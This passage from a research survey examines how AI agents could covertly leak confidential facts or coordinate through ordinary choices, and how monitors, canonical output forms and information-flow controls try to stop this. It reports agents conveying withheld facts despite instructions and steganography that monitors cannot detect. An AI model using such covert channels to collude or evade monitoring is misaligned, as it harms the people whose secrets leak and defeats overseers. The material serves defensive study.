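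The probe trained on free choices is still a weak alarm. It caught 45% of attempts while raising false alarms in 1% of honest episodes. If one episode in a thousand involved collusion, then over 100,000 episodes the probe would catch 45 of the 100 attempts and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine. A human or a slower test could investigate the alarms, but the other 55 attempts would go unnoticed.

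These studies are mainly about agents that conspire to influence a group's decision. An agent that leaks a secret out of habit may have no instruction or plan for a probe to find. Rose and colleagues found something similar when they moved from instructed to uninstructed collusion. In one set of uninstructed tests, agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes, and the probes transferred only partially.

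A monitor is also limited by what it can access. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) considers platforms on which companies deploy their own agents, for instance to bid for contracts. A monitor on such a platform cannot see the weights, activations or private prompts of an agent that another organisation runs. The manufacturer buying crates is in a better position, because the agent that might leak is its own. But if it rents the underlying model from a developer, it may see only the text, and the developer would have to run the probe. Schroeder de Witt also warns that such methods detect a channel only if the model's internal features are intelligible, which deliberate obfuscation can prevent.

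### Paired records and test runs

A company auditing its own agent could record each action together with the private information in the agent's context, without showing these records to an outside monitor. The software around the agent should write the records, not the agent itself, because a dishonest agent could falsify them. The company would also need to protect the records, since they contain another copy of the private information.

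Such records are most useful when the secret varies. A hospital's scheduling agent deals with thousands of patients, so an auditor can check whether it offers different appointment times to those with a certain diagnosis. But a manufacturer is rarely sold. If a sale was pending throughout the period covered by the log, the auditor may find a preference for short-notice suppliers but cannot tell whether the agent would have chosen differently without the sale. The auditor also has to choose which facts to examine, because a mailbox contains far too many to test them all, and some of any thousands of comparisons will look suspicious by chance.

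Even if a sale was pending throughout, the company can change the secret in test runs, because it can invent both versions. In the trade-union test, the researchers had also planted the private facts themselves, so they always knew which fact lay behind each choice.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the agent picks short-notice suppliers 75% of the time when its mailbox contains a message about a sale and 25% of the time when it doesn't, a few dozen runs will usually be enough to show the difference. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the company would need roughly 2,500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test. With a difference that small, each order would leak only about 0.001 bits, so for many purposes the company could accept the remaining uncertainty. A passive monitor has no comparable way to show that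 a leak is small.

Test runs have to resemble real work closely enough that the agent treats them the same way, and Anwar and colleagues note that current models show increasing awareness of being evaluated. The company could vary real orders instead, for example by planting a false report of a sale, but that might mislead people as well as the agent. The company would also struggle to test for a deliberate arrangement by posing as the supplier. Schroeder de Witt points out that an overseer can no longer pass for the other party once agents can authenticate their messages, as Simmons's prisoners did.

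## Coordination between agents, and how much harm a small signal can do

A signal that no monitor can detect is still useless if the receiver doesn't know what it means. Agents that share an understanding of what a choice means have a *convention*. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines this as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. For example, driving on the right lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where the others are going.

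Agents can develop a shared convention in several ways. Someone may arrange it beforehand, for instance by giving both agents the same instructions. Agents that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, may interpret an action the same way without prior arrangement. A receiver can also learn from experience. For example, a supplier whose customers were often sold soon after signing short-notice contracts might learn to treat such a contract as a sign of a coming sale.

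A convention can be private to two agents. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained groups of ten agents to pick out pictures for one another using symbols that had no meaning at the start. When every agent both sent and received messages, the group converged on similar symbols and scored 74% on a measure of shared usage. When half the agents only sent and half only received, the score was 16%, because each sender had its own language and the receivers learnt them all. Both groups reached 95% success, but the one with fixed roles needed about 20 million interactions instead of 500,000. An overseer who has worked out how one pair of agents communicates may therefore know little about how another pair does.

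### Focal points and correlated equilibrium

People who have never been in contact can sometimes coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained this with *focal points*, options that stand out and that each person expects the other to notice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random guesses would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

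Standard game theory does not predict those numbers. Its solutions are *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Two players who both say 83 are in equilibrium, and so are two who both say 50. Aharon and colleagues therefore add a measure of *salience*, or how strongly each equilibrium stands out to a player, and define a focal point as the equilibrium with the highest salience. Players who find different equilibria salient may share no focal point.

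A shared signal can solve the same problem. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann described what is now called a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players base their choices on related signals and none of them can gain by departing from the plan if the others follow it. Suppose two suppliers can each tender for one of two contracts, one worth a profit of 2 and the other a profit of 1. If they tender for the same contract, they compete the profit away. The table gives supplier A's profit first:

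| | B tenders for the large contract | B tenders for the small contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenders for the large contract | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| A tenders for the small contract | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The suppliers have two good joint plans but no way of knowing which to follow. Without agreed roles, the equilibrium is for each to try for the large contract two times in three. They then choose different contracts only four times in nine, and each earns 2/3 on average.

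Suppliers A and B can avoid competing if both see the same coin toss. On heads, A tenders for the large contract and B for the small one, and on tails they swap. Each earns 1.5 on average. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin, because a supplier assigned the small contract would earn 0 instead of 1 by trying for the large one. A single shared bit is enough to select between the two plans, and the customer loses all the benefit of competition. The coin works because both suppliers attach the same plans to heads and tails, even though it contains no information about the contracts.

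Schroeder de Witt points out that game theorists generally assume such signals are available, without asking whether a monitor could detect or block them. An agent's choice among compliant actions can serve the same purpose as the coin, but unlike the coin, it can also depend on a secret.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether language models can form conventions without anyone in charge. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a larger group.

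With all four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter. This happened by round 15 with three of the models and took longer with the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A because each already preferred it.

Other preferences appeared only through interaction. Agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and choosing between Q and M initially picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction they picked it 56.3% of the time, and M became the stronger convention. An auditor who tested these agents one at a time would have missed this. Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to convert everybody else ranged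 from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been repeating training text about such experiments. They showed the instructions to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that the models' responses assumed a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. A memorised script also could not easily explain why a determined minority overturned a convention.

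This dispute matters for research that uses models to study human societies, but less for hidden signalling, because a convention is equally useful to a receiver whether the two agents learned it from the same training data or worked it out together.

Later evidence suggests that models do both. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with twelve small open models, and ten formed conventions. Six did so by 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of these six, and their agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the same five models took 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same name as before. Shared training had given their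 agents a common preference, and interaction turned that preference into a convention. In a standard model, agents with no such preference need a median of 2,076 interactions.

Aharon and colleagues studied coordination without any interaction. They put 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham to more than 20 models, asking each question 90 times with the answers in varying order. Their *coordination index* is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If mⱼ of n players choose answer j, then

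CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Multiplying the index by the number of possible answers gives a normalised index, which is about 1 when players choose at random. For example, suppose ten players each choose one of four answers. If seven choose the same answer and the other three each choose a different one of the remaining answers, the index is 0.47 and the normalised index is 1.87.

When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group because their answers varied less.

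More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first answer in a shuffled list. Using a larger model helped more reliably. In a bargaining game with partly conflicting interests, Aharon and colleagues paired two models with recorded choices by students. The students averaged 18.8 points with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B, while the models' own scores were almost the same.

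In *Despite Instructions* (2026), some pairs of frontier models, but not others, came to convey a withheld fact through acceptable messages.

The experiments with letters and multiple-choice questions show that models often share a sense of what stands out, especially when they are closely related. They do not show that models would agree on which confidential fact to reveal. The agents had an incentive or an instruction to match each other's choices in most of these tests, and they chose from a short list. An agent with access to a mailbox can choose from thousands of facts, and its receiver may not know what is in the mailbox.

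### Why a limit on bits may not limit harm

For leaks that a customer could not close, Lampson's advice was to limit their capacity. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not be enough when both the sender and the receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what to communicate and why. This *strategic confinement problem* arises from four premises:

1. Some information can still get through, because closing the channel completely would usually stop the agent from doing useful work.
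2. The sender can reason about what to reveal, and the receiver can reason about what the sender would have wanted to reveal.
3. The two share enough background knowledge to settle on the same fact without discussing it.
4. The confidential data includes a fact that takes very few bits to convey but would do great harm if it got out.

Suppose a bank's agent reads a customer's 200-page loan file and then chooses between two equally suitable surveyors, which gives it one bit to signal with. A strategic agent could use that bit to reveal whether the customer is likely to default, rather than an arbitrary detail such as whether their house number is odd. The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, but the agents don't need to communicate this if both already regard default as the most important question about a borrower.

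Schroeder de Witt accepts that, in one sense, this is ordinary data compression. Limits on capacity already allow for every possible code, so they remain correct. But a sender can choose which information to keep according to the damage it would do. A designer who infers a limit on harm from a limit on bits has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the sender will not do this.

That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary program, since nothing would lead it to pick a credit score over any other part of a record. Schroeder de Witt considers the assumption unsafe for agents that have learnt their behaviour. Training can lead to one of many equally good conventions, depending on chance details such as the starting values of a model's weights. An outsider who can't repeat the training generally can't predict which convention the agents will use.

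### Three ways to restore the inference

According to Schroeder de Witt, a designer can still infer a limit on harm from a limit on bits by establishing any one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The tests with the union officer suggest that an agent can reveal a private fact without any strategy for doing so. If a habit reveals the most sensitive fact in a customer's file, the customer suffers the same harm as from a deliberate signal. Showing that an agent is not strategic may therefore offer limited reassurance. A designer would also need evidence that the agent's habits do not disproportionately reveal damaging facts.

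It is hard to show that two agents have too little in common to coordinate, since any two language models were trained on much of the same text. A fact may also be so obviously important that almost any receiver would think of it. A lack of common ground is more plausible when the damaging fact is obscure, such as which of a thousand components in a prototype has failed, and the agents have had no chance to agree on a code.

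The channel's capacity must be well below the entropy of the damaging fact, not just below it. If a patient has a 50% chance of having a certain diagnosis, the diagnosis has an entropy of 1 bit. If a remedy limits the leakage to half a bit, a receiver could still identify the diagnosis correctly up to 89% of the time. The figure falls to 68% with a limit of 0.1 bits and to 56% with 0.01 bits, compared with 50% for guessing. Schroeder de Witt recognises that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the damaging fact, which for a strategic sender amounts to removing the channel.

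Rare diagnoses make the problem worse. A diagnosis that affects 1% of patients has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits would allow complete disclosure. Average leakage is low because most patients don't have the condition, and an observer learns little from confirming that. But for a patient who does have it, the observer's estimate rises from 1% to 100%.

### A diagnosis and a terabyte

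An agent that can leak at most 3 bits through each order for crates would need about 2.7 trillion orders to send a terabyte (8 trillion bits), but only one to send a yes-or-no diagnosis. A limit on capacity can therefore protect a secret that is useful only in bulk, such as the weights of a large AI model, but not the diagnosis.

The size of a file does not show how much harm a small leak from it could do. A terabyte of clinical trial data may be worthless to a rival in small pieces, but one bit could reveal whether the drug worked. A capacity limit protects the company only if the harm is spread across the data, so that no short summary would cause most of it. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits often work in such cases.

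Encryption keys are an intermediate case. A 512-bit key would take 171 orders to send, and a few of its bits would normally be little use. But a receiver who gets all of them may be able to read everything the key protects, so the harm can rise sharply as the last bits arrive instead of growing steadily with each bit.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes two kinds of system. In a *fixed-source* system, leaking a small, fixed amount of information is enough to compromise security. In a *continuous-source* system, the leak must stay above a certain rate to do so. A system that stores a patient's diagnosis is the first kind, and one that carries a live video feed from a guarded building would usually be the second.

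### The rates in the Orange Book

The best-known official limits on covert channels are rates. They appear in the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* starts from the premise that slow channels are less of a threat than fast ones and that slowing them down can also slow legitimate work. It gives three figures:

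| Maximum rate of the channel | Guidance |
| --- | --- |
| More than 100 bits per second | High; a system with such a channel should not be called secure |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible |

The figure of 100 bits per second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, later remarked that these terminals were teletypes, and that some channels in computer hardware carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Millen also doubted that slow channels were safe, giving the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at one bit per second. A terabyte would take about 250,000 years at that rate.

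An agent can signal far more slowly than this and still do harm. If the purchasing agent orders crates once a month, its 3 bits per order come to about a millionth of a bit per second. That is far below the rate at which the guideline recommends auditing, yet the first order could reveal that the company is about to be sold. The guideline was meant for systems that handled large amounts of classified material, though, and it gave its figures as suitable for most settings. NIST now lists the Orange Book and its companion volumes as outdated and keeps them only for historical purposes.

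Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that even a capacity of zero does not guarantee safety. For example, a channel might take one tick of a clock to send the first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third, and so on. Its average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so its capacity, which is a long-run rate, is zero. Yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed supplementing capacity with a *small message criterion* for how much covert communication a system can tolerate, which takes into account the length of the message and how accurately it arrives.

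For agents, limiting the total number of bits would be better than limiting bits per second, because a total limit would at least count the first order. It would still treat all bits as equally harmful.

### Weighting a leak by what it is worth

*Quantitative information flow*, the branch of computer security that measures leaks, has tools for telling harmful bits from harmless ones. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g-leakage*, which depends on what an adversary stands to gain. A *gain function* g(w, s) gives the benefit of making guess w, or taking action w, when the secret is s. Before seeing anything, the adversary picks the option with the best expected gain:

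V(before) = max over w of Σ p(s) g(w, s)

After seeing the agent's action, the adversary can pick the best option for that action. Averaging the resulting gain over all the actions the agent might take gives V(after), and

g-leakage = log₂ [V(after) / V(before)]

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have or not have a certain diagnosis, and the patient's file number is equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the diagnosis. An insurer gains $10,000 by correctly guessing whether the patient has the diagnosis and nothing by knowing the file number. Without a leak, the insurer expects to gain $5,000. If an agent's choice reveals the diagnosis, the expected gain doubles to $10,000, so the g-leakage is 1 bit. If the choice reveals only whether the file number is even, the expected gain stays at $5,000 and the g-leakage is zero. Mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

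This measure seems at first to contradict Schroeder de Witt. If gains are never negative, seeing which of M possible actions was taken can multiply an observer's expected gain by at most M. The observer could respond the same way without seeing the action, so each action contributes no more to the expected gain than the best uninformed option already earns. A choice between two actions can therefore at most double the observer's expected gain. The slides *An Axiomatic Approach to Quantitative Information Flow* list a related upper limit as a useful property of gain functions.

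Doubling a large sum is still serious, and the limit does not hold if a wrong decision can lose money. Suppose outsiders give the sale of the manufacturer a 10% chance. A speculator who buys its shares will make $1 million if a sale is pending and lose $1 million if not. Buying without knowing which would lose $800,000 on average, so the speculator does not buy and gains nothing. If the crate order reveals whether a sale is pending, the speculator buys only when it is, and gains $100,000 on average. The order leaks 0.47 bits. With stakes a hundred times as large, the same 0.47 bits would be worth $10 million, so the number of bits alone does not limit the gain.

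In practice, the gain function is hard to choose. A company has to anticipate who might receive the information and what they would do with it, and its own loss may differ from the receiver's gain. For example, a patient whose employer learns of a diagnosis may lose a career, while the employer saves only a little sick pay. A designer can base the function on the patient's loss instead, but then has to estimate that loss.

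Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this field had already separated leakage from harm. The remaining difference is that its models usually fix the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents may decide which fact to pass on. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) partly closes this gap with *maximal g-leakage*, the largest proportional increase in the adversary's expected gain over all the functions of the secret that the adversary might want to guess. A designer who uses this measure does not have to predict which fact the agents will select. But somebody still has to judge which facts would be the most damaging, because a proportional increase does not show how much money or suffering is at stake.

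### Would a more capable overseer keep up?

Schroeder de Witt argues that greater capability helps agents more than their overseer. More capable agents may be better at signalling, and a more capable overseer should be better at understanding messages, testing agents and finding channels. But the overseer's gains are mostly in controlling information, and agents can counter each of them. They can disguise their messages, authenticate each other so that the overseer cannot pose as one of them, and use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact. Agents' gains in planning, writing software and understanding what others know directly help them turn a small signal into coordinated action. These abilities also make agents commercially useful, so developers will keep improving them.

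This reply is persuasive against an overseer that relies on watching messages, since Pandey and colleagues proved that some signalling leaves no trace in the messages for any monitor to find. But an overseer could also limit harm by searching the confidential data for the facts that would do the most damage if revealed, and concentrating its protection on those. If two agents settle on a fact because it is the obvious one, an overseer running on the same model has a good chance of predicting it. The agents keep their advantage when they share something the overseer lacks, such as a secret key or a private language like the ones the fixed senders and receivers developed.

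Greater ability does not always help the agents. Aharon and colleagues found that larger models coordinated better, but longer reasoning did not improve coordination. When a checker accepts only one output, even the most capable agent cannot signal through its choice of output. The balance therefore depends partly on how much choice a designer leaves open, which Schroeder de Witt's comparison of abilities does not take into account.

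Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should plan for some signals to get through undetected and make sure they cannot cause unacceptable harm. For example, a company might require human approval before an agent that receives confidential signals from another can move large sums of money. This works only if the company controls the receiving agent, so it would not stop the speculator from buying shares. Schroeder de Witt also suggests that regulators consider not only who may communicate with whom, but also what agents know in common and what they are likely to find salient, though he admits it is far from clear what tools could govern either of these.

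## Canonical outputs and limits on what the agent knows

A passive monitor must judge an agent by outputs that may look exactly like an honest agent's. A defender can do better by removing a condition for signalling, either by leaving the agent only one acceptable output or by withholding the private facts from it. Canonicalisation takes the first approach by reducing equivalent outputs to one fixed form.

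### From a draft to a fixed form

Suppose the purchasing agent writes its order for crates as an email. A program outside the agent intercepts the draft and does three things:

1. It parses the draft to find the supplier, the item, the quantity and the delivery date. If any of these is missing, it rejects the draft.
2. It discards everything else, including the greeting, the wording and the order of the sentences.
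3. It writes the four values into a standard order form, always in the same sequence and spelling.

The supplier receives only the form. Two drafts that order the same goods from the same supplier produce identical forms, so the agent's phrasing no longer carries any information. Running the program on a finished form leaves it unchanged, so software that reads the form gets the same four values it would have got from the draft.

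The form still names one of eight suppliers, and that choice can carry up to 3 bits. To remove this signal, the manufacturer needs a public tie-break rule, fixed before the agent reads anything confidential. The simplest rule is to pick the tied supplier that comes first alphabetically. The program applies the rule itself and overrules the agent if necessary. Suppliers late in the alphabet may stop quoting if they never win, so the manufacturer might prefer to rotate through the list, giving the first order to the first supplier, the second order to the second, and so on.

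Either rule works only if the agent can't influence what goes into it. An agent that decides which suppliers to ask for quotes, or reports their prices, can affect which supplier wins, so the software should collect the quotes directly. The order's other fields need rules too. An agent that is free to order 400 crates or 401 could signal in the last digit, as bidders did before the FCC introduced preset bids. The manufacturer could calculate the quantity from its stock records instead.

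A fixed rule can also reveal private data that affects eligibility. If the rule is to choose the first eligible supplier alphabetically, someone who sees an order skip the first supplier might infer a confidential complaint against it. To reduce such leaks, Beimel and colleagues design algorithms that usually give the same answer for two nearly identical sets of valid solutions, so removing one supplier from the eligible list would seldom change the result.

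### How much can still get through

Pandey and colleagues prove two kinds of limit on what a canonical message can reveal. Write C for the message after canonicalisation and K for the number of possible forms. Then, however the agent behaves,

I(S; C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ K

An output with only one possible form carries no information, and one with 17 possible forms carries at most 4.09 bits. This limits how much information the agent can send but not what the information is about, so an agent that ignored its task could use all 4.09 bits to send secret information.

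The other limit depends on how well the agent does its task. Suppose the facts the task needs, R, determine one correct form, and the agent's message ends up in a different form with probability ε. For the rest of the private state, N,

I(N; C | R) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. The first term covers whether an error occurred, and the second covers which of the K − 1 wrong forms appeared. If the agent makes no errors, both terms are zero.

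A simpler limit applies to a yes-or-no fact B that is *balanced*, meaning that it is equally likely to be true or false whatever the task facts are:

I(B; C | R) ≤ 2ε

If the error rate is ε, the leakage is at most 2ε, and nobody can guess the fact from the form with probability greater than ½ + ε.

Pandey and colleagues tested a canonicaliser, a program that reduces each message to a standard form, on the incident reports they had used to test monitors. Their model's messages had a line for the fault, a line for its severity and a one-sentence summary. The program kept only the fault and severity, which together determine one of 16 routes, and replaced any message it could not parse with the word REJECT, so there were 17 possible outputs. It saw only the message, not the private record, and did not correct wrong routes.

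Before canonicalisation, the receiver recovered the first signalling sender's private bit every time. Afterwards, the same decoding method was right 49.95% of the time, no better than chance. The receiver's routing decision stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons, as it had to, because the program used the receiver's own parser. The comparisons therefore confirm only that the software worked as designed.

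The limit matters more than the 49.95% because a receiver might find a better way to read the canonical forms. The sender misrouted 115 of the 8,192 incidents, or 1.40%, so the general formula gives a limit of about 0.163 bits in the test data. Because the private bit was balanced by design, the limit falls to about 0.028 bits, and no method of reading the forms could have been right more than 51.40% of the time. Allowing for chance in the sample raises the limit to 0.033 bits at 95% confidence.

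### Why a shared key does not help, and errors do

A secret key shared by the sender and receiver can defeat monitoring completely. Pandey and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, even an auditor who knows the true secret behind every message would see nothing unusual. The limits on canonical messages still hold when the sender and receiver share a key.

The correct form depends only on the task facts, so it is the same whether the secret is "yes" or "no" and whatever the key is. A key helps a receiver interpret differences between messages, but here there is no difference to interpret unless the agent makes an error. The agent might use the key to decide when to make errors, but the limit still applies for each key at that key's error rate, and these rates average to the overall error rate.

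Errors are therefore the *residual channel*, the one that remains after the remedy. An agent can leak more through the form only by making more errors. The operator can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of incidents against the right answers, without knowing the secret or deciding whether any mistake was deliberate. However, the limit is no tighter for an honest but careless agent than for a dishonest one with the same error rate. At an error rate of 50%, the limit for a balanced fact is a full bit, which is all the information in the fact, so it guarantees nothing.

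A low error rate also guarantees little if the secret is rare, such as the diagnosis that affects 1% of patients. This secret isn't balanced, so only the general limit applies, and the 0.163 bits from the experiment are more than the secret's whole entropy. An agent that made a mistake exactly when a patient had the diagnosis would have an error rate of 1%, and anyone who could recognise the mistakes would learn which patients had it. The error rate has to be far below the frequency of a rare fact to protect it.

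All of this assumes that the task has a single correct output. An incident about a failed disk belongs with the storage team, but the operator has no record that shows which of several adequate marketing slogans an agent should have chosen. The operator would have to invent a rule for picking one, and for some tasks devising such a rule is a difficult mathematical problem.

### When the first valid solution is hard to find

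In the exam timetable, a program can easily standardise the order of the days by renaming them. The day with the alphabetically first subject becomes Monday, and the day with the first subject not already on Monday becomes Tuesday. The grouping of subjects is the hard part, because after the renaming the agent can still choose which subjects share a day.

A program could in principle list every possible timetable in a fixed order and accept only the first valid one. It can easily check that a timetable is valid by looking for clashes, but to confirm that it is the first valid one, the program must rule out every timetable before it. Twenty subjects can be spread over three days in about 3.5 billion ways, and forty subjects in about 10¹⁹ ways. Good software avoids trying them one by one, but no known method is fast in every case.

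Giving the same answer each time can take much more work, even when valid answers are plentiful. In the problem *Find1*, the task is to find a 1 in a long list of zeros and ones, a large share of which are ones. Checking random positions finds a 1 after a few tries, however long the list is. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) shows that if the answer has to be the same 1 nearly every time, any method, even on a quantum computer, must check a number of positions that grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length. Making the list a hundred times longer raises that minimum tenfold.

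Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, began the study of fast algorithms that use random numbers but, with high probability, return the same correct solution on every run. This solution is called the *canonical* one. They named these methods Bellagio algorithms, and later researchers call them *pseudodeterministic*.

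One of their examples uses two algebraic formulas that are not equivalent. A witness to the difference is any set of numbers for which the formulas give different results, and almost any random set will do. To find a canonical witness, the algorithm fixes the first variable at the lowest value for which the formulas can still differ, then does the same for the second variable, and so on. It uses random trials to check whether they can still differ. The trials vary from run to run, but the answers almost never do, so the algorithm almost always finds the same witness. Gat and Goldwasser prove more generally that a search problem has a pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when it can be broken down into yes-or-no questions that a randomised algorithm can answer quickly and reliably. Which problems allow this is still an important open question, according to *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms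 for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025).

### Proving that a solution is the canonical one

A pseudodeterministic algorithm constrains an agent's output only if the agent runs it. A dishonest agent could run something else and submit another valid solution, just as an ECDSA signer can depart from the formula it promised to use. The checker therefore needs evidence that the submitted solution is canonical.

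*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies how a powerful but untrusted prover can supply this evidence to a verifier with limited computing power. Its definition has two main requirements. An honest prover must get the verifier to accept the canonical solution with a probability of at least two thirds. A dishonest prover must not be able to get the verifier to accept any other solution with a probability above one third. Repeating the exchange can make the probability of error as small as required.

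They show that this is possible for *graph isomorphism*, the problem of matching the points of two networks that are the same except for their labels. Highly symmetrical networks have many valid matchings. The prover goes through the points in order and proves at each step that no earlier option would have worked, so the verifier ends up with the first valid matching.

Such proofs probably do not exist for NP-complete problems, the hardest of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a proof with a fixed number of exchanges for even one NP-complete problem would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems that most computer scientists believe never ends. This holds however the canonical solution is chosen, not just when it is the first. Fitting exams into three days without clashes is an NP-complete problem, so a school can't expect a general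 method for proving that a timetable is canonical. But the result concerns the worst case as problems grow, and a small school could still compute whether its timetable is canonical.

Many business problems are easier, including *linear programming* tasks such as splitting an order among suppliers at the lowest total cost, where several splits may cost the same. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) chooses a canonical split from the cheapest ones by giving as much as possible to the first supplier, then to the second, and so on. It alters the problem very slightly so that this split becomes the only optimal one, and the prover supplies a standard certificate of optimality. For a problem with d variables and constraints, checking the certificate takes time proportional to d², whereas the fastest known way to solve the problem took about d²·³⁷.

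Goemans and colleagues also suggest using such proofs for the public constants in cryptographic systems. A central authority that chooses the constants might know a hidden weakness in them, as many cryptographers suspect happened with Dual EC DRBG. If the authority has to prove that its constants are the canonical solution to a published problem, it is not free to pick ones with a weakness it knows about.

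If no convenient proof exists, a company can run its own deterministic solver with fixed settings and ignore the agent's solution. This takes as much computing as solving the problem, and the agent's only remaining job is to describe the problem correctly.

### Keeping the secret from the agent

A choice can't depend on a fact that never reaches the agent. If V stands for everything the agent has seen and A for its action,

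I(S; A) ≤ I(S; V)

so the agent can't leak more about a secret than its inputs contain. This limit holds for free text, timing and everything else the agent does, and nobody has to define a correct output. The manufacturer could simply give the purchasing agent no access to the mailbox.

Removing the email about the sale may not be enough, because other material can hint at the sale. Suppose the agent can still see a calendar that shows a meeting with lawyers in 80% of weeks when a sale is pending and in 20% of other weeks. If there is a 50% chance that a sale is pending, one week's calendar contains about 0.28 bits of information about it, and the agent could leak all 0.28 bits.

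Separation is harder for a general assistant, which is useful because it can read the user's mail, manage their calendar and place their orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs that limit what such an assistant can access. For example, AirGapAgent restricts the private data that enters a conversation, and IsolateGPT isolates the assistant's applications from one another.

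*Information-flow control* lets an agent handle confidential data but restricts where the results may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything derived from two documents inherits both restrictions. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before the agent uses a tool, such as email, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if a recipient is not allowed to read the data.

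Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so the software treats all of it as having done so. Once the purchasing agent had read an email meant only for the directors, the check would block it from sending an order to any supplier. The FIDES system avoids some of this blocking by hiding restricted data from the main model. The model sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on something in the contents, a second model with no access to tools can answer a question about them in a restricted format, such as yes or no.

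Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of which contain planted instructions from an attacker. By the researchers' count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent built on the model GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the software checked the labels. The protection had a cost even when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
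| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worst relative to the basic agent on travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of these tasks.

These tests provide little evidence about hidden signals. They measured resistance to planted instructions, and FIDES hid data from the main model only if it came from an untrusted source, regardless of whether it was confidential. The formal guarantee is also narrower than noninterference. It stops confidential data from flowing directly into a message, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order, and the formal model does not cover timing. If each supplier had its own ordering tool,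 the choice of supplier could reveal confidential data despite the guarantee. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an attacker's instructions but can still reveal that the company is for sale.

Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has opened a confidential source. This would severely limit a general assistant, but it would barely restrict an agent that only buys crates and has no need to open the mailbox.

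### Two firewalls around an assistant

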